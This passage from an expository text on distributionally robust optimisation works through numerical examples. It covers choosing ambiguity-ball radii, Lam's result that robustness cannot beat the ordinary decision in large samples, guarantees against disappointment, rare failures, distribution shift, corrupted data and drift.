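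The bound on the loss can also hold when the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. Suppose demand on the baker's busiest day in five is really 12 cakes instead of 16, with everything else as recorded. Moving a fifth of the probability by 4 cakes gives a distance of 0.8, so the true distribution lies outside her ball of radius 0.5. But her average daily loss from making 11 cakes would be only 2.6, well below her bound of 6.5.

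Guaranteeing a bound only requires estimating the average loss of the available decisions well enough, which is easier than locating the whole distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report that if the true distribution is continuous and the losses depend smoothly on the decision, a radius proportional to √(log m / N) can give a similar guarantee, where m is the number of quantities and N is the number of data points. Halving that radius takes four times as much data in any dimension. With the same amount of data, going from 10 quantities to 1,000 makes the radius only about 1.7 times as large.

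### Choosing the radius from data

In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap. In cross-validation, the analyst holds back part of the data, uses the rest to compute a robust decision at each of several radii, and repeats this with different parts held back. She then chooses the radius whose decisions give the lowest loss on the held-back data.

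The analyst can instead use the bootstrap to choose a radius that gives a reliable bound. She draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and solves the DRO problem on each. She then checks whether the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss on the observations left out of that sample. For 95 per cent reliability, she takes the smallest radius that passes this check in 95 per cent of the new samples.

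These aims can lead to different radii. For the baker, cross-validation cannot help select a radius because every radius leads to 11 cakes, but the radius still determines whether her stated bound is reliable. Both methods also assume that future observations will resemble the ones she held back or left out.

### Learning the centre and the radius

The centre can be a predicted distribution instead of the sample. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026), a preprint from August, uses one model to predict the distribution and another to predict how far off that prediction will be. The guarantee of Theorem 3.5 extends to any centre, provided the ball contains the true distribution with the required probability.

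To meet this condition, Guo calibrates the radius on practice tasks. The shortfall in each task is the true distance from the centre to the truth minus the predicted radius. With 99 practice tasks and a target of 95 per cent, Guo ranks the shortfalls from smallest to largest and adds the 95th to the next predicted radius. This guarantees 95 per cent coverage on average if the new task is exchangeable with the practice tasks, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. The method requires the true distances, or upper bounds on them, which are available in simulations but seldom with real data.

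Guo tested the approach on 25,000 simulated stocking problems like the baker's, with a cost of 1 for each unsold unit and 4 for each unit short. The samples ranged from 20 to 500 observations, and the target coverage was 95 per cent.

| Centre and radius | Ball contained the truth | Mean radius | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Predicted, learned radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
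| Predicted, learned and calibrated radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Predicted, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The bootstrap fell short of the target coverage but led to the best decisions. The three methods with a predicted centre had the same regret because, as in the baker's problem, the radius does not affect how much to stock. Calibration had almost no effect because the learned radius already met the target. The calibrated method's coverage held only on average, ranging from 84 to 98 per cent across combinations of demand distribution and sample size.

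How much a predicted centre improves with data depends on the model. When Guo fitted a mixture of bell curves, the distance to the truth fell from 6.9 with 20 observations to 1.5 with 500, close to the fivefold fall expected from 25 times as much data at a 1/√N rate. With a single bell curve, the distance fell only from 9.2 to 7.1. Some of the true distributions were skewed or had several peaks, which no single bell curve can match, so a ball around that centre would need a large radius even with unlimited data.

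Guo also simulated 4,000 investment problems, using an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. In a small check, the approximation was off by about 25 per cent on average. By this measure, balls with a bootstrap radius never contained the true distribution. The calibrated balls, with a radius almost five times as large, contained it in 95.3 per cent of the problems. Yet with either radius the computed worst case was a valid upper bound on the true expected loss in every problem, and Guo found no statistically detectable difference in regret between the two.

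## How much is a robust decision worth as the sample grows?

Guo's larger balls contained the true distribution more often without leading to detectably better decisions, so whether robustness helps depends partly on what counts as a gain. Suppose again that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the decision will be evaluated under the same distribution. The ordinary decision minimises the average loss on the sample. A natural way to judge any decision is by its optimality gap, its true expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss.

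### Why the advantage should vanish

Lam (2021) proved in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that in smooth problems with far more observations than decision variables, no robust decision can beat the ordinary one by this measure.

A power company forecasts tomorrow's demand, and its loss is the square of its error. The best forecast is the true mean μ, so a forecast x has an optimality gap of (x − μ)². If demand has a standard deviation of 10, the average demand over n past days has an expected gap of 100/n. If demand also rises far above its mean on a few very cold days but never falls far below it, the worst distribution in a divergence ball gives the cold days extra weight, so the robust forecast is the sample average plus a margin. A margin of m raises the expected gap to about 100/n + m².

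| Margin | Gap after 100 days (ordinary: 1) | Gap after 10,000 days (ordinary: 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10/n | 1.01 | 0.010001 |
| 10/√n | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10/n^(1/4) | 11 | 1.01 |

Lam shows that the same three cases arise in general. Write x* for the best decision and λ for the amount of robustness, which is the radius for a Wasserstein ball and the square root of the radius for a divergence ball. The robust decision then misses x* by about Y/√n + λK, where Y is random sampling error and K is the direction in which robustness pushes the decision. If the decision is a single number, and H is the curvature of the expected loss at x*, the gap is about

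(H/2) · (Y²/n + 2λKY/√n + λ²K²).

The first term is the ordinary decision's gap. The second averages zero because sampling error is equally likely to go in either direction, and the third is never negative. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the two extra terms become negligible and the robust decision becomes as good as the ordinary one. If λ shrinks at the rate 1/√n, the robust decision stays worse by a constant factor. If λ shrinks more slowly, that factor grows with the sample size.

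The guaranteed Wasserstein radius shrinks like N^(−1/m) when each outcome consists of m quantities. With three or more quantities, this is slower than 1/√N, so a decision based on that radius compares increasingly badly with the non-robust decision as N grows, unless robustness does not change the decision. A chi-squared ball with a fixed confidence level has a radius proportional to 1/N. Its square root therefore shrinks like 1/√N, which is the middle case.

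With a margin of 10/√n, the robust forecast is closer to μ than the ordinary one whenever the sample average is more than half a standard error too low, which happens in about 31 per cent of samples. But Lam's theorem shows that the ordinary decision has the lower expected penalty, up to an error that becomes negligible in large samples, for every penalty that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate. The result therefore holds even for someone who especially dislikes large gaps.

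The theorem also covers regularisation. A well-known result shows that a suitable penalty on large weights always improves a regression, but the improvement is too small to contradict the theorem. If the company's true mean is 50, then after 100 days, shrinking the sample average towards zero by the best possible amount reduces the expected gap from 1 to about 0.9996. Lam calculates that such gains are of order 1/n², while the gap is of order 1/n.

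Under a well-behaved parametric model, the decision that minimises posterior expected loss and the ordinary decision perform equally well in the limit. But if the model is wrong, this part of the theorem compares decisions by their loss under the best-fitting model, not under the true distribution.

### Small samples and abrupt choices

Lam's theorem in favour of the ordinary decision assumes that the number of decision variables stays fixed as the sample grows and that the decision responds smoothly to the data. Lam also notes that in some stocking problems another method beats the ordinary decision at every sample size. Penalties that favour sparse models can help when there are many variables. In some non-smooth problems, the ordinary decision's gap shrinks only like 1/√n, and a chi-squared ball can speed this up to 1/n.

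A choice between two options is never smooth, since a small change in the data can flip it. Suppose a firm can buy from a supplier who charges 10 per order or from one whose charges vary with a standard deviation of 10, and it has records of 100 orders from the second. In a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the worst-case average cost is about √ρ standard deviations above the sample average. A radius of 0.01 therefore adds about 1 to the second supplier's worst-case average cost and nothing to the first's.

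If the second supplier really costs 10.5 on average, the ordinary firm picks it by mistake in 31 per cent of samples and the robust firm in 7 per cent. If it costs 9.5 on average, the ordinary firm wrongly rejects it in 31 per cent of samples and the robust firm in 69 per cent. Robustness helps here if variable options tend to be worse than they look, and hurts if they don't.

### A steadier reward

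A robust decision might still be worthwhile because its results vary less. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) studied a version of DRO that penalizes distance from the sample instead of fixing a radius. A parameter δ sets the amount of robustness. They proved that, for small δ and large samples, robustness lowers the variance of the reward in proportion to δ but lowers its mean only in proportion to δ². Robustness also changes the mean by a term of order δ/n, which can be positive or negative and disappears as the sample size n grows.

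For example, the baker might now have a larger shop, where each cake costs 1 to make and sells for 4, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

| Cakes made | Average profit | Variance of profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 112.5 | 9,844 | 99.2 |
| 70 | 112.0 | 8,689 | 93.2 |
| 65 | 110.5 | 7,506 | 86.6 |

Making 75 cakes gives the highest average profit. If she makes five fewer, the average falls by 0.4 per cent and the variance by 12 per cent. If she makes ten fewer, the fall in variance roughly doubles, to 24 per cent, but the fall in average profit quadruples, to 1.8 per cent. Average profit is flat at its peak, so the first small step away costs almost nothing, while the variance is already falling. (The robust baker made more cakes earlier, because she was then counting the cost of her mistakes and feared high demand. Someone who counts profit fears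 low demand.)

Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They fitted a robust classifier to 569 breast cancer samples and used the bootstrap to estimate its performance on new data. A moderate amount of robustness improved the average log-likelihood by about 1.1 per cent and cut its variance by about 33 per cent. They also chose portfolios of ten assets from only 50 months of returns, so that model uncertainty would be large. Every level of robustness lowered expected utility, but one lowered it by only 0.07 per cent while cutting the variance by 42 per cent. Cross-validation is usually based only on the average, so it would have selected no robustness here. Uncertainty balls with the conventional confidence levels of 90 to 99 per cent gave very conservative portfolios.

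This advantage does not fade with more data. In the baker's table, she knows the distribution of demand exactly and can still trade average profit for lower variance. Since she faces no ambiguity, the lower variance protects her only against risk. An ordinary decision-maker could get the same protection by choosing a risk-averse utility function.

Lam makes this objection and adds that variance matters little when someone uses a decision many times. Over a year, making 70 cakes instead of 75 lowers the standard deviation of the baker's average daily profit from about 5.2 to 4.9, but gives up 0.5 a day in profit. The two results don't contradict each other, because Lam ranks decisions by their true expected loss, while Gotoh and colleagues also give weight to the spread.

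Gotoh and colleagues give a second reason to care about variance, one closer to ambiguity. When a reward is widely spread, its average is more sensitive to errors in the model. In a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01 around the baker's distribution, the lowest average profit is about 102.6 for 75 cakes and 102.7 for 70, so the robust choice is 70. With a radius of 0.001, the lowest average is about 109.4 for 75 cakes and 109.1 for 70, so 75 is better again. If the distribution stays fixed, more data justify a smaller ball, so this second reason does weaken as the sample grows.

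### Promises that are rarely broken

A lender or a hospital board might care less about achieving the lowest cost than about never exceeding the predicted cost. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) call it disappointment when the true expected cost of the chosen decision is higher than predicted. They require the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially with the sample size n, roughly as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. Among all methods that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the least pessimistic predictions.

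They allowed any method, robust or not, that turns the observed frequencies into a continuous cost prediction. When the outcome has finitely many possible values, the unique answer is a form of DRO. Its ambiguity set is a KL ball around the observed frequencies. The divergence is measured from those frequencies to the other distribution, which allows for outcomes not yet observed. The ball's radius, r, stays the same as the sample grows.

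For small r, the prediction exceeds the sample average cost by about √(2r) standard deviations. The table compares this margin at r = 0.01 with the margin that keeps the chance of underestimating a given decision's cost at 5 per cent.

| Observations | Margin for a fixed 5 per cent chance | Margin for r = 0.01 | e^(−rn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
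| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

The margin can shrink as the sample grows if the chance of disappointment is held at 5 per cent. An exponential guarantee requires that chance to fall exponentially with the sample size, so the extra data make disappointment rarer but leave the prediction just as pessimistic.

A constant radius keeps the decision permanently away from the best one, as Lam's analysis predicts. With r = 0.01, the baker can promise an average profit of about 98.5 if she makes 75 cakes and about 98.8 if she makes 70. The robust decision, 70 cakes, lets her promise 0.3 more but earns her 0.5 less. Van Parys and colleagues proved that this is the best way to make promises of that strength, and Lam proved that it does not increase profit. Lam accepts that a reliable upper estimate of cost can be the right aim when the stakes are high.

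Most people seem to have little reason to want a guarantee as strong as the one in the bottom row of the table. In *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) found three regimes in how the best method changes with the strength of the guarantee.

If the probability of disappointment is allowed to fall more slowly than exponentially, the best method adds a penalty based on the variance of the loss. Suppose it must fall at least as fast as e^(−√n), the confidence level that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest. The same approximation then gives a margin of about 0.14 standard deviations after 10,000 observations and 0.045 after a million, so robustness fades slowly. If the probability must fall exponentially, the best method is the KL ball with its constant radius.

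If it must fall faster than exponentially, the best method is classical robust optimisation, which protects against the worst possible outcome and ignores probabilities. An outcome of probability p is missing from n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls only exponentially, so no sample can be strong enough evidence to rule anything out. The baker would always have to plan for having no customers, and so would make no cakes.

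### Data of unknown quality

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, studied a learner who, unlike the learners so far, does not know how reliable her data are. She wants to know whether the true state is 0 or 1, and starts with even odds. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability π, which could be anything from 1/2 (pure noise) to 1. A maxmin chooser would assume pure noise and ignore the data, so Che and colleagues use minimax regret. They measure regret as the expected squared difference between her belief and that of a learner who knows π.

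Suppose she sees a single signal pointing to state 1. An informed learner would assign state 1 probability π. If she assigns it probability a, her regret is (π − a)², which is largest when π is either 1 or 1/2. She minimizes the largest regret by choosing a = 3/4, which makes the regret 1/16, or 0.0625, in both cases. If the signal points to state 0, her belief in state 1 is 1/4 by symmetry. With two signals, their solution implies that her belief moves to about 0.79 or 0.21 if the signals agree and stays at 1/2 if they don't, and the largest regret falls to about 0.043.

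One might expect the largest regret to fall to zero with enough signals, but it levels off. Che and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks π, knowing how many signals she will see. In large samples, the opponent's best strategy is to mix pure noise, with a probability of about 0.52, with signals that have

π ≈ 1/2 + 0.8/√n.

Each signal points to the true state with probability 0.58 when there are 100 signals and 0.508 when there are 10,000. As n grows, each signal weakens just enough to keep the total evidence the same. The expected number of signals for the true state is always about 1.6 standard deviations above half, which is enough to sway an informed learner but not enough to show that the signals are more than noise. By their formulas, the regret settles at about 0.033. They prove that it also stays positive for other measures of regret and for signals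 with more than two values.

A real instrument's precision does not depend on how often someone plans to use it, so the result is better read as a limit on what one can promise in advance. At every sample size, some possible precision would leave the decision maker with substantial regret. If the true precision is fixed at 0.508, regret is greatest at a sample of about 10,000, and a million signals would settle the question.

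Che and colleagues confirm this for any fixed π above 1/2. The robust learner's belief converges to the truth, but her expected squared error shrinks only like e^(−C√n), where C is about 3.2 × (2π − 1), while the informed learner's shrinks exponentially in n. Suppose π is 0.6 and exactly 60 per cent of the signals point to state 1. After 100 signals, the informed learner is 99.97 per cent sure of state 1, while the robust learner is only about 88 per cent sure, according to the large-sample formula. To reach 99 per cent, the informed learner needs about 57 signals and the robust learner about 350.

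With very few signals, the robust learner's belief can instead be too high. After one signal of precision 0.6, her belief is 0.75 when it should be 0.6, because she is guarding against the possibility that the signal was decisive.

Her caution slows her learning, but she still learns the truth, unlike in the model of Reshidi and colleagues, where precision can vary between signals. An informed learner is also a high standard to compare her with. Someone who assumed a precision of 0.6 would do very well if that were true, but would become far too confident if the signals were noise.

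### A disaster that has not happened yet

The large-sample results give little information about events so rare that the sample may not contain any. Suppose a machine might fail, and a failure costs 10,000. A precaution that costs 1 per use prevents the loss but still lets us see whether the machine would have failed. The machine has run n times without a failure.

If the failure rate is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that gives such a record at least a 5 per cent chance solves

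(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. The precaution is worthwhile if p is above 1 in 10,000. A worst-case reasoner uses the upper bound as the rate, expects to lose 30,000/n per use without the precaution, and so keeps it until n is about 30,000. An ordinary decision-maker uses the observed rate, which is zero, and drops the precaution after the first use.

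The switching point is 3 times the loss divided by the cost of the precaution.

| Loss from one failure | Clean uses before dropping the precaution | Time at 100 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 million | 3 million | 82 years |
| 1 billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

A precaution that costs a tenth as much is worth keeping ten times as long. The first factor rises from 3 to about 4.6 if we require 99 per cent confidence, or to about 4.7 if the record contains a single failure. Learning eventually makes the precaution redundant in every row, but in the lower rows this takes longer than a human lifetime.

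The worst-case reasoner spends a total of about three times the possible loss on precautions before giving them up, however large that loss is. In the original example, that is 30,000, all of it wasted if the machine can't fail.

Dropping the precaution at once can be cheaper if the first failure is survivable. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary decision-maker saves about 1,000 in precautions, on average, before losing 10,000, so the mistake costs about 9,000. The observed rate is then well above 1 in 10,000, and the decision-maker restores the precaution. But if 10,000 copies of the machine run before anyone hears of the first failure, the expected loss is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the precautions. If the first failure ends the business, the decision-maker has no chance to use what it learned from that failure.

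A Bayesian can be more cautious than the ordinary decision-maker. Someone who starts by considering every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely expects a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n uses without a failure, and keeps the precaution for about 10,000 uses. The worst-case reasoner keeps it three times as long, but both keep it longer than the ordinary decision-maker mostly because they don't treat a clean record as proof of safety. The Bayesian's switching point depends on the prior, though, and someone who thought from the start that failures were probably very rare would drop the precaution much sooner on the same record.

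The result also depends on the strength of the guarantee. In a KL ball of the kind Van Parys and colleagues use, a failure that has never occurred can have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r), which is about r. If r is fixed at 0.01, the worst-case loss without the precaution stays at about 100 per use, so someone who insists on that guarantee keeps the precaution however many uses pass without a failure. Setting r to 3/n restores the 95 per cent bound and the switch away from the precaution at 30,000 uses.

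## What does a change between training and deployment do to these guarantees?

A machine's record of running without failure is good evidence about its next use only if conditions stay the same. The statistical guarantees for robust decisions similarly assume that the decision is evaluated under the distribution that produced the data. Distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one in deployment.

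### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients that show who had a fever and who had flu. Of the 100 patients with flu, 80 had a fever. Of the 900 without flu, 180 had a fever. The clinic wants to use these records for next year's patients.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same. This could happen if a new phone line persuaded many people without a fever to stay at home. Under label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still comes with the same mix of inputs. An epidemic of the same flu would have this effect. Under concept shift, the relation between input and outcome itself changes, for example because another virus with the same symptoms displaces half of the flu cases. (Label shift also changes the chance of flu given a fever, but Bayes' rule gives the new chance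 once the clinic knows the new flu rate.)

| Patients | Have a fever | Flu among those with a fever | Flu among those without | Have flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 26% | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 44% | 31% | 2.7% | 15% |
| Label shift | 44% | 73% | 14% | 40% |
| Concept shift | 26% | 15% | 1.4% | 5% |

If the clinic sees that 44 per cent of its new patients have a fever, it can't tell from this alone whether 15 or 40 per cent have flu. Under the concept shift in the last row, the share with a fever doesn't change. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with sensors. A sensor may respond to each pressure as before, but the same reading can support a different prediction if the pressures it measures have changed.

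### Sampling error and shift

Let P̂ be the sample, P the distribution that produced it and Q the distribution in deployment. For any distance d that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the Wasserstein distance,

d(P̂, Q) ≤ d(P̂, P) + d(P, Q).

The first term on the right is sampling error, which falls as the sample grows. The second is the shift, which does not depend on the sample. If the sampling error is at most 1/√N and the shift is 0.05, a ball around the sample needs the following radius to guarantee that it contains Q.

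| Observations | Sampling error | Shift | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

A radius of 1/√N covers only the sampling error and eventually becomes too small as N grows. The triangle inequality also implies that Q is at least 0.05 − 1/√N from the sample. With more than 1,600 observations, this distance exceeds 1/√N, so the ball cannot contain Q. With fewer observations, it might contain Q by chance.

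Kuhn and colleagues note that a robust problem turns into the ordinary one as its radius shrinks to zero. If the distribution shifts after training, however, that ordinary problem is solved for the training distribution instead of the deployment one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero, which makes DRO a tool against overfitting but not against shifts of a fixed size.

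Their own bounds measure excess loss in deployment. For the ordinary decision, the bound includes the shift distance multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss, and they give an example in which this linear dependence cannot be improved. For DRO, the bound uses the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball, so a radius of 0.03 reduces a shift of 0.05 to 0.02. But the DRO bound also includes a penalty that grows with the radius.

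### A margin that keeps its value

The power company from the previous section forecasts demand, and its loss is the square of its error. Suppose it has 10,000 days of records and knows that new customers will raise mean demand by between 0 and 5. The ordinary forecast is the past average. The robust forecast adds 2.5 to that average, which minimises the largest possible gap to the best forecast.

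| Rise in mean demand | Gap of the ordinary forecast | Gap with a margin of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 6.26 |
| 2.5 | 6.26 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 25.01 | 6.26 |

More records can remove only the 0.01 due to sampling error. The margin costs the company 6.25 if demand doesn't rise and saves it 18.75 if demand rises by 5. Lam's result that robustness cannot beat the ordinary decision does not apply here, because it compares the decisions under the distribution that produced the data.

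The company also has to know something about the direction of the shift. If mean demand could just as easily fall by 5, a margin of 2.5 would raise the largest gap from about 25 to about 56, and the best margin would be zero. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which accepts a somewhat higher baseline loss so that its loss grows more slowly as the distribution moves away. They find that DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated.

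### Tuning on the wrong data

Developers often choose the amount of robustness by cross-validation, which tends to remove the protection against shift. Held-out training data come from the same distribution as the rest, so they can only measure how much robustness helps against sampling error. On the power company's held-out days, the margin of 2.5 adds 6.25 to the average loss. With 100 such days, the standard error of this difference is about 5, so the company might keep the margin by chance. With 10,000 days, it is 0.5, and the company will almost certainly drop the margin. In problems like this one, the radius chosen on held-out data therefore tends to zero, regardless of the shift to come. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that gains from tuning carried over to mild shifts but had almost no correlation with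 performance under severe ones.

A better test is to hold out whole environments, such as hospitals or years. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the tensile strength of steel with intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes. The intervals contained 91.0 per cent when the held-out samples were random but only 83.1 per cent when the test held out whole groups of grades. Holding out environments helps with tuning only if the next environment differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.

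Otherwise the radius has to come from outside the sample. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, say that choosing the radius for an unknown shift is only partly a statistical problem, because the choice also depends on how the decision-maker views the changes that might occur.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a classifier trained in one setting will do in another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. For every classifier h in a class H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

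ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4 √( (2D log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The left side is the error on the new user's email (the target). The first term on the right is the error on the existing users' email (the source).

The second term, ½ d̂, measures how much the two sets of email differ in ways that filters in H can detect. Any two filters in H disagree on some fraction of the emails in each set. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of filters, is ½ d̂. Estimating it requires emails from both sets but no labels.

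The third term corrects for the error in that estimate. In this term, m′ is the number of unlabelled emails from each group and D measures how complex the class is. For D = 10 and a million emails from each group, the term is still about 0.07 at 95 per cent confidence.

The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the single filter h* that has the lowest such sum.

The proof applies the triangle inequality to disagreements between filters. Suppose h* is wrong on 1 per cent of the existing users' email and 2 per cent of the new user's, and the trained filter is wrong on 2 per cent of the existing users' email. The two filters then disagree on at most 3 per cent of the existing users' email. If ½ d̂ is exactly 0.15, they disagree on at most 3 + 15 = 18 per cent of the new user's email. Since h* is wrong on 2 per cent of the new user's email, the trained filter is wrong on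 at most 20 per cent of it.

With unlimited data from both groups, only the third term disappears. The source error can fall to the lowest the class allows, d̂ settles at its true value, and λ does not change. The bound is an upper limit, so the filter may do much better than 20 per cent, but more email from existing users cannot guarantee that it will.

Concept shift can raise λ without raising d̂. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as everyone else, but newsletters, a tenth of the total, count as spam only for the new user. Then d̂ is zero, and unlabelled email cannot reveal the difference. But any filter that looks only at the email is wrong about each newsletter for either the new user or the others, so λ is at least 0.1.

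A few labels from the new user can help. Ben-David and colleagues also study filters trained on a weighted average of the errors in both groups, with weight α on the new user's. This average differs from the new user's error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), where d is the true value that d̂ estimates. In the example, this bound is 0.18 with no weight on the new user's labels and 0.036 with α = 0.8. But a large α makes the filter depend more on a small sample, so the best α depends on both the size of the shift and the number of labels.

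### When a shift can be learned

Under covariate shift, the clinic can correct its records by importance weighting. It weights each old patient by how common that kind of patient is now, divided by how common it was in training. Those with a fever get a weight of 0.44/0.26 ≈ 1.69, and those without get 0.56/0.74 ≈ 0.76. The weighted number of flu cases per 1,000 patients is then

80 × 1.69 + 20 × 0.76 ≈ 150,

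which gives the flu rate of 15 per cent in the table. The clinic needs no new flu tests for this, only the new patients' temperatures. In this case more data really do remove the effect of the shift.

Under label shift, temperatures are also enough. If the new flu rate is π, the share of patients with a fever is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). Setting this to 0.44 gives π = 0.4. The clinic therefore needs to know which kind of shift has occurred before it can interpret the new temperatures, and it could find out with a small number of flu tests.

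Importance weighting also requires overlap: every kind of patient in deployment must appear in training. Suppose children make up 1 per cent of 1,000 training patients and 90 per cent of deployment patients. Each of the ten children in training gets a weight of 90, and the weighted sample is only about as informative as 12 equally weighted patients. If training included no children, their weight would be 0.9/0, which is undefined. The records would then give only a range for the overall flu rate, as with the lost patients earlier. For example, if half of the deployment patients are children and 10 per cent of the adults have flu, the overall rate could be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent.

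Real shifts may also change every part of the data distribution slightly. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, trained a model to predict incomes from Californian census data and then added data from Puerto Rico. As the Puerto Rican share grew, the prediction error for Texas fell and then rose, while the error for Washington state rose from the start. Importance weighting did not prevent either rise. Their alternative gives all records from the same place the same weight, chosen so that the combined data match the target state's mix of about 500 occupations. It gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero for Washington and kept the error low in both states.

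### Estimating how large the shift is

Even when the details of a shift are unknown, past environments may indicate its size. Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume that the shift consists of many small, random changes that raise or lower the probabilities of events. Under their model, every average moves by a random amount with the same typical size, τ, measured in standard deviations. An analyst can therefore estimate τ from averages known in both the old and new environments and apply it to an average known only in the old one.

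Suppose the averages known for both an old hospital and a new one typically differ by 0.05 standard deviations. If the outcome of interest has a standard deviation of 10, a 95 per cent interval for its average at the new hospital is about ±1, even with unlimited records from the old one. An ordinary interval, which accounts only for sampling error, would be ±0.02 after a million records. Adding the variance from the difference between hospitals makes the correct interval 1.1 times as wide as the ordinary one after 100 records, 5 times after 10,000 and 50 times after a million.

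In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) had earlier proposed a way to do this with a single dataset. The analyst estimates the same quantity by several reasonable methods and checks whether the answers differ by more than sampling error would explain. The shift must affect the methods differently, because a bias they all share would not make their answers differ.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the approach on 680 studies from 65 sites, in which different laboratories had repeated the same experiments. They predicted results at one site from another. Intervals that ignored shift or corrected only for covariate shift contained the actual result too rarely. But the remaining shift, in outcomes given the observed characteristics, was often no larger than the observed covariate shift on a standard scale. Intervals based on this pattern had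 valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

This gives some information about the part of a shift that unlabelled data cannot show directly. However, the laboratories were all trying to follow the same protocol. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may fail if, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. The pattern would also be a poor guide to how spammers change their messages to get past a filter.

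When we know nothing about the new environment, the amount of relevant evidence depends on the number of past environments. Five hospitals with a million patients each provide only five examples of how hospitals differ. An estimate of the spread from five normally distributed values is typically off by about a third. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, also states that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge, and estimates it from past contexts.

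### Corrupted records

Changes in the world after training and errors in the training data call for different responses. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish them by timing. In DRO, an imagined opponent chooses the worst deployment distribution after the decision is made. In robust statistics, the opponent has already corrupted the data, and the statistician tries to undo the damage, for example by minimising the loss under the most favourable reconstruction of the original data.

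The two responses can change a decision in opposite directions. The baker recorded demand of 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16 cakes, and making 11 looks best on these raw records. If the 16 should have been recorded as 10, she should make 10. If the 16 is correct and such days come to make up more than a quarter of the total, she should make 16. Robust statistics reduces the influence of the unusual record, while a divergence ball increases it. Using the wrong method may give a worse result than trusting the data.

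More records of the same quality don't remove the effect of corruption either. Blanchet and colleagues report that when a fraction ε of n records is corrupt and the clean data follow a well-behaved distribution such as the normal, the best achievable squared error in estimating a D-dimensional mean is of the order of D/n or ε², whichever is larger. Once the sample is large enough that ε² exceeds D/n, only cleaner data or better knowledge of the corruption will help.

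### A world that keeps moving

A system that goes on learning after deployment can correct for a single shift by collecting data from the new distribution. If the world keeps changing, though, old data go out of date while new data arrive. Suppose a learner tracks a mean that can move by at most v per step, using observations with standard deviation σ. It averages the last w observations, whose average age is about w/2, so its error is at most about

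σ/√w + vw/2.

The first term is sampling error and the second is the lag behind the current mean. The sum is smallest at w = (σ/v)^(2/3), where it equals 1.5 σ^(2/3) v^(1/3). For σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is 100 observations.

| Observations averaged | Sampling error | Lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |

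The error stays at about 0.15 whether the learner has 100 past observations or a billion. The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve it. The 0.15 figure allows for the mean to keep moving in one direction at full speed. If the possible change instead grows with the square root of elapsed time, as it typically does in a random walk, the same calculation gives a window of about 1,500 observations and an error of about 0.05.

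Some drift is predictable. If the mean rose by exactly 0.001 at every step, a learner could fit the trend and correct for the lag, and a longer history would help again. The limit applies when the learner knows only how fast the mean can move, much as Epstein and Schneider's learner knows only what the next administrator is allowed to do.

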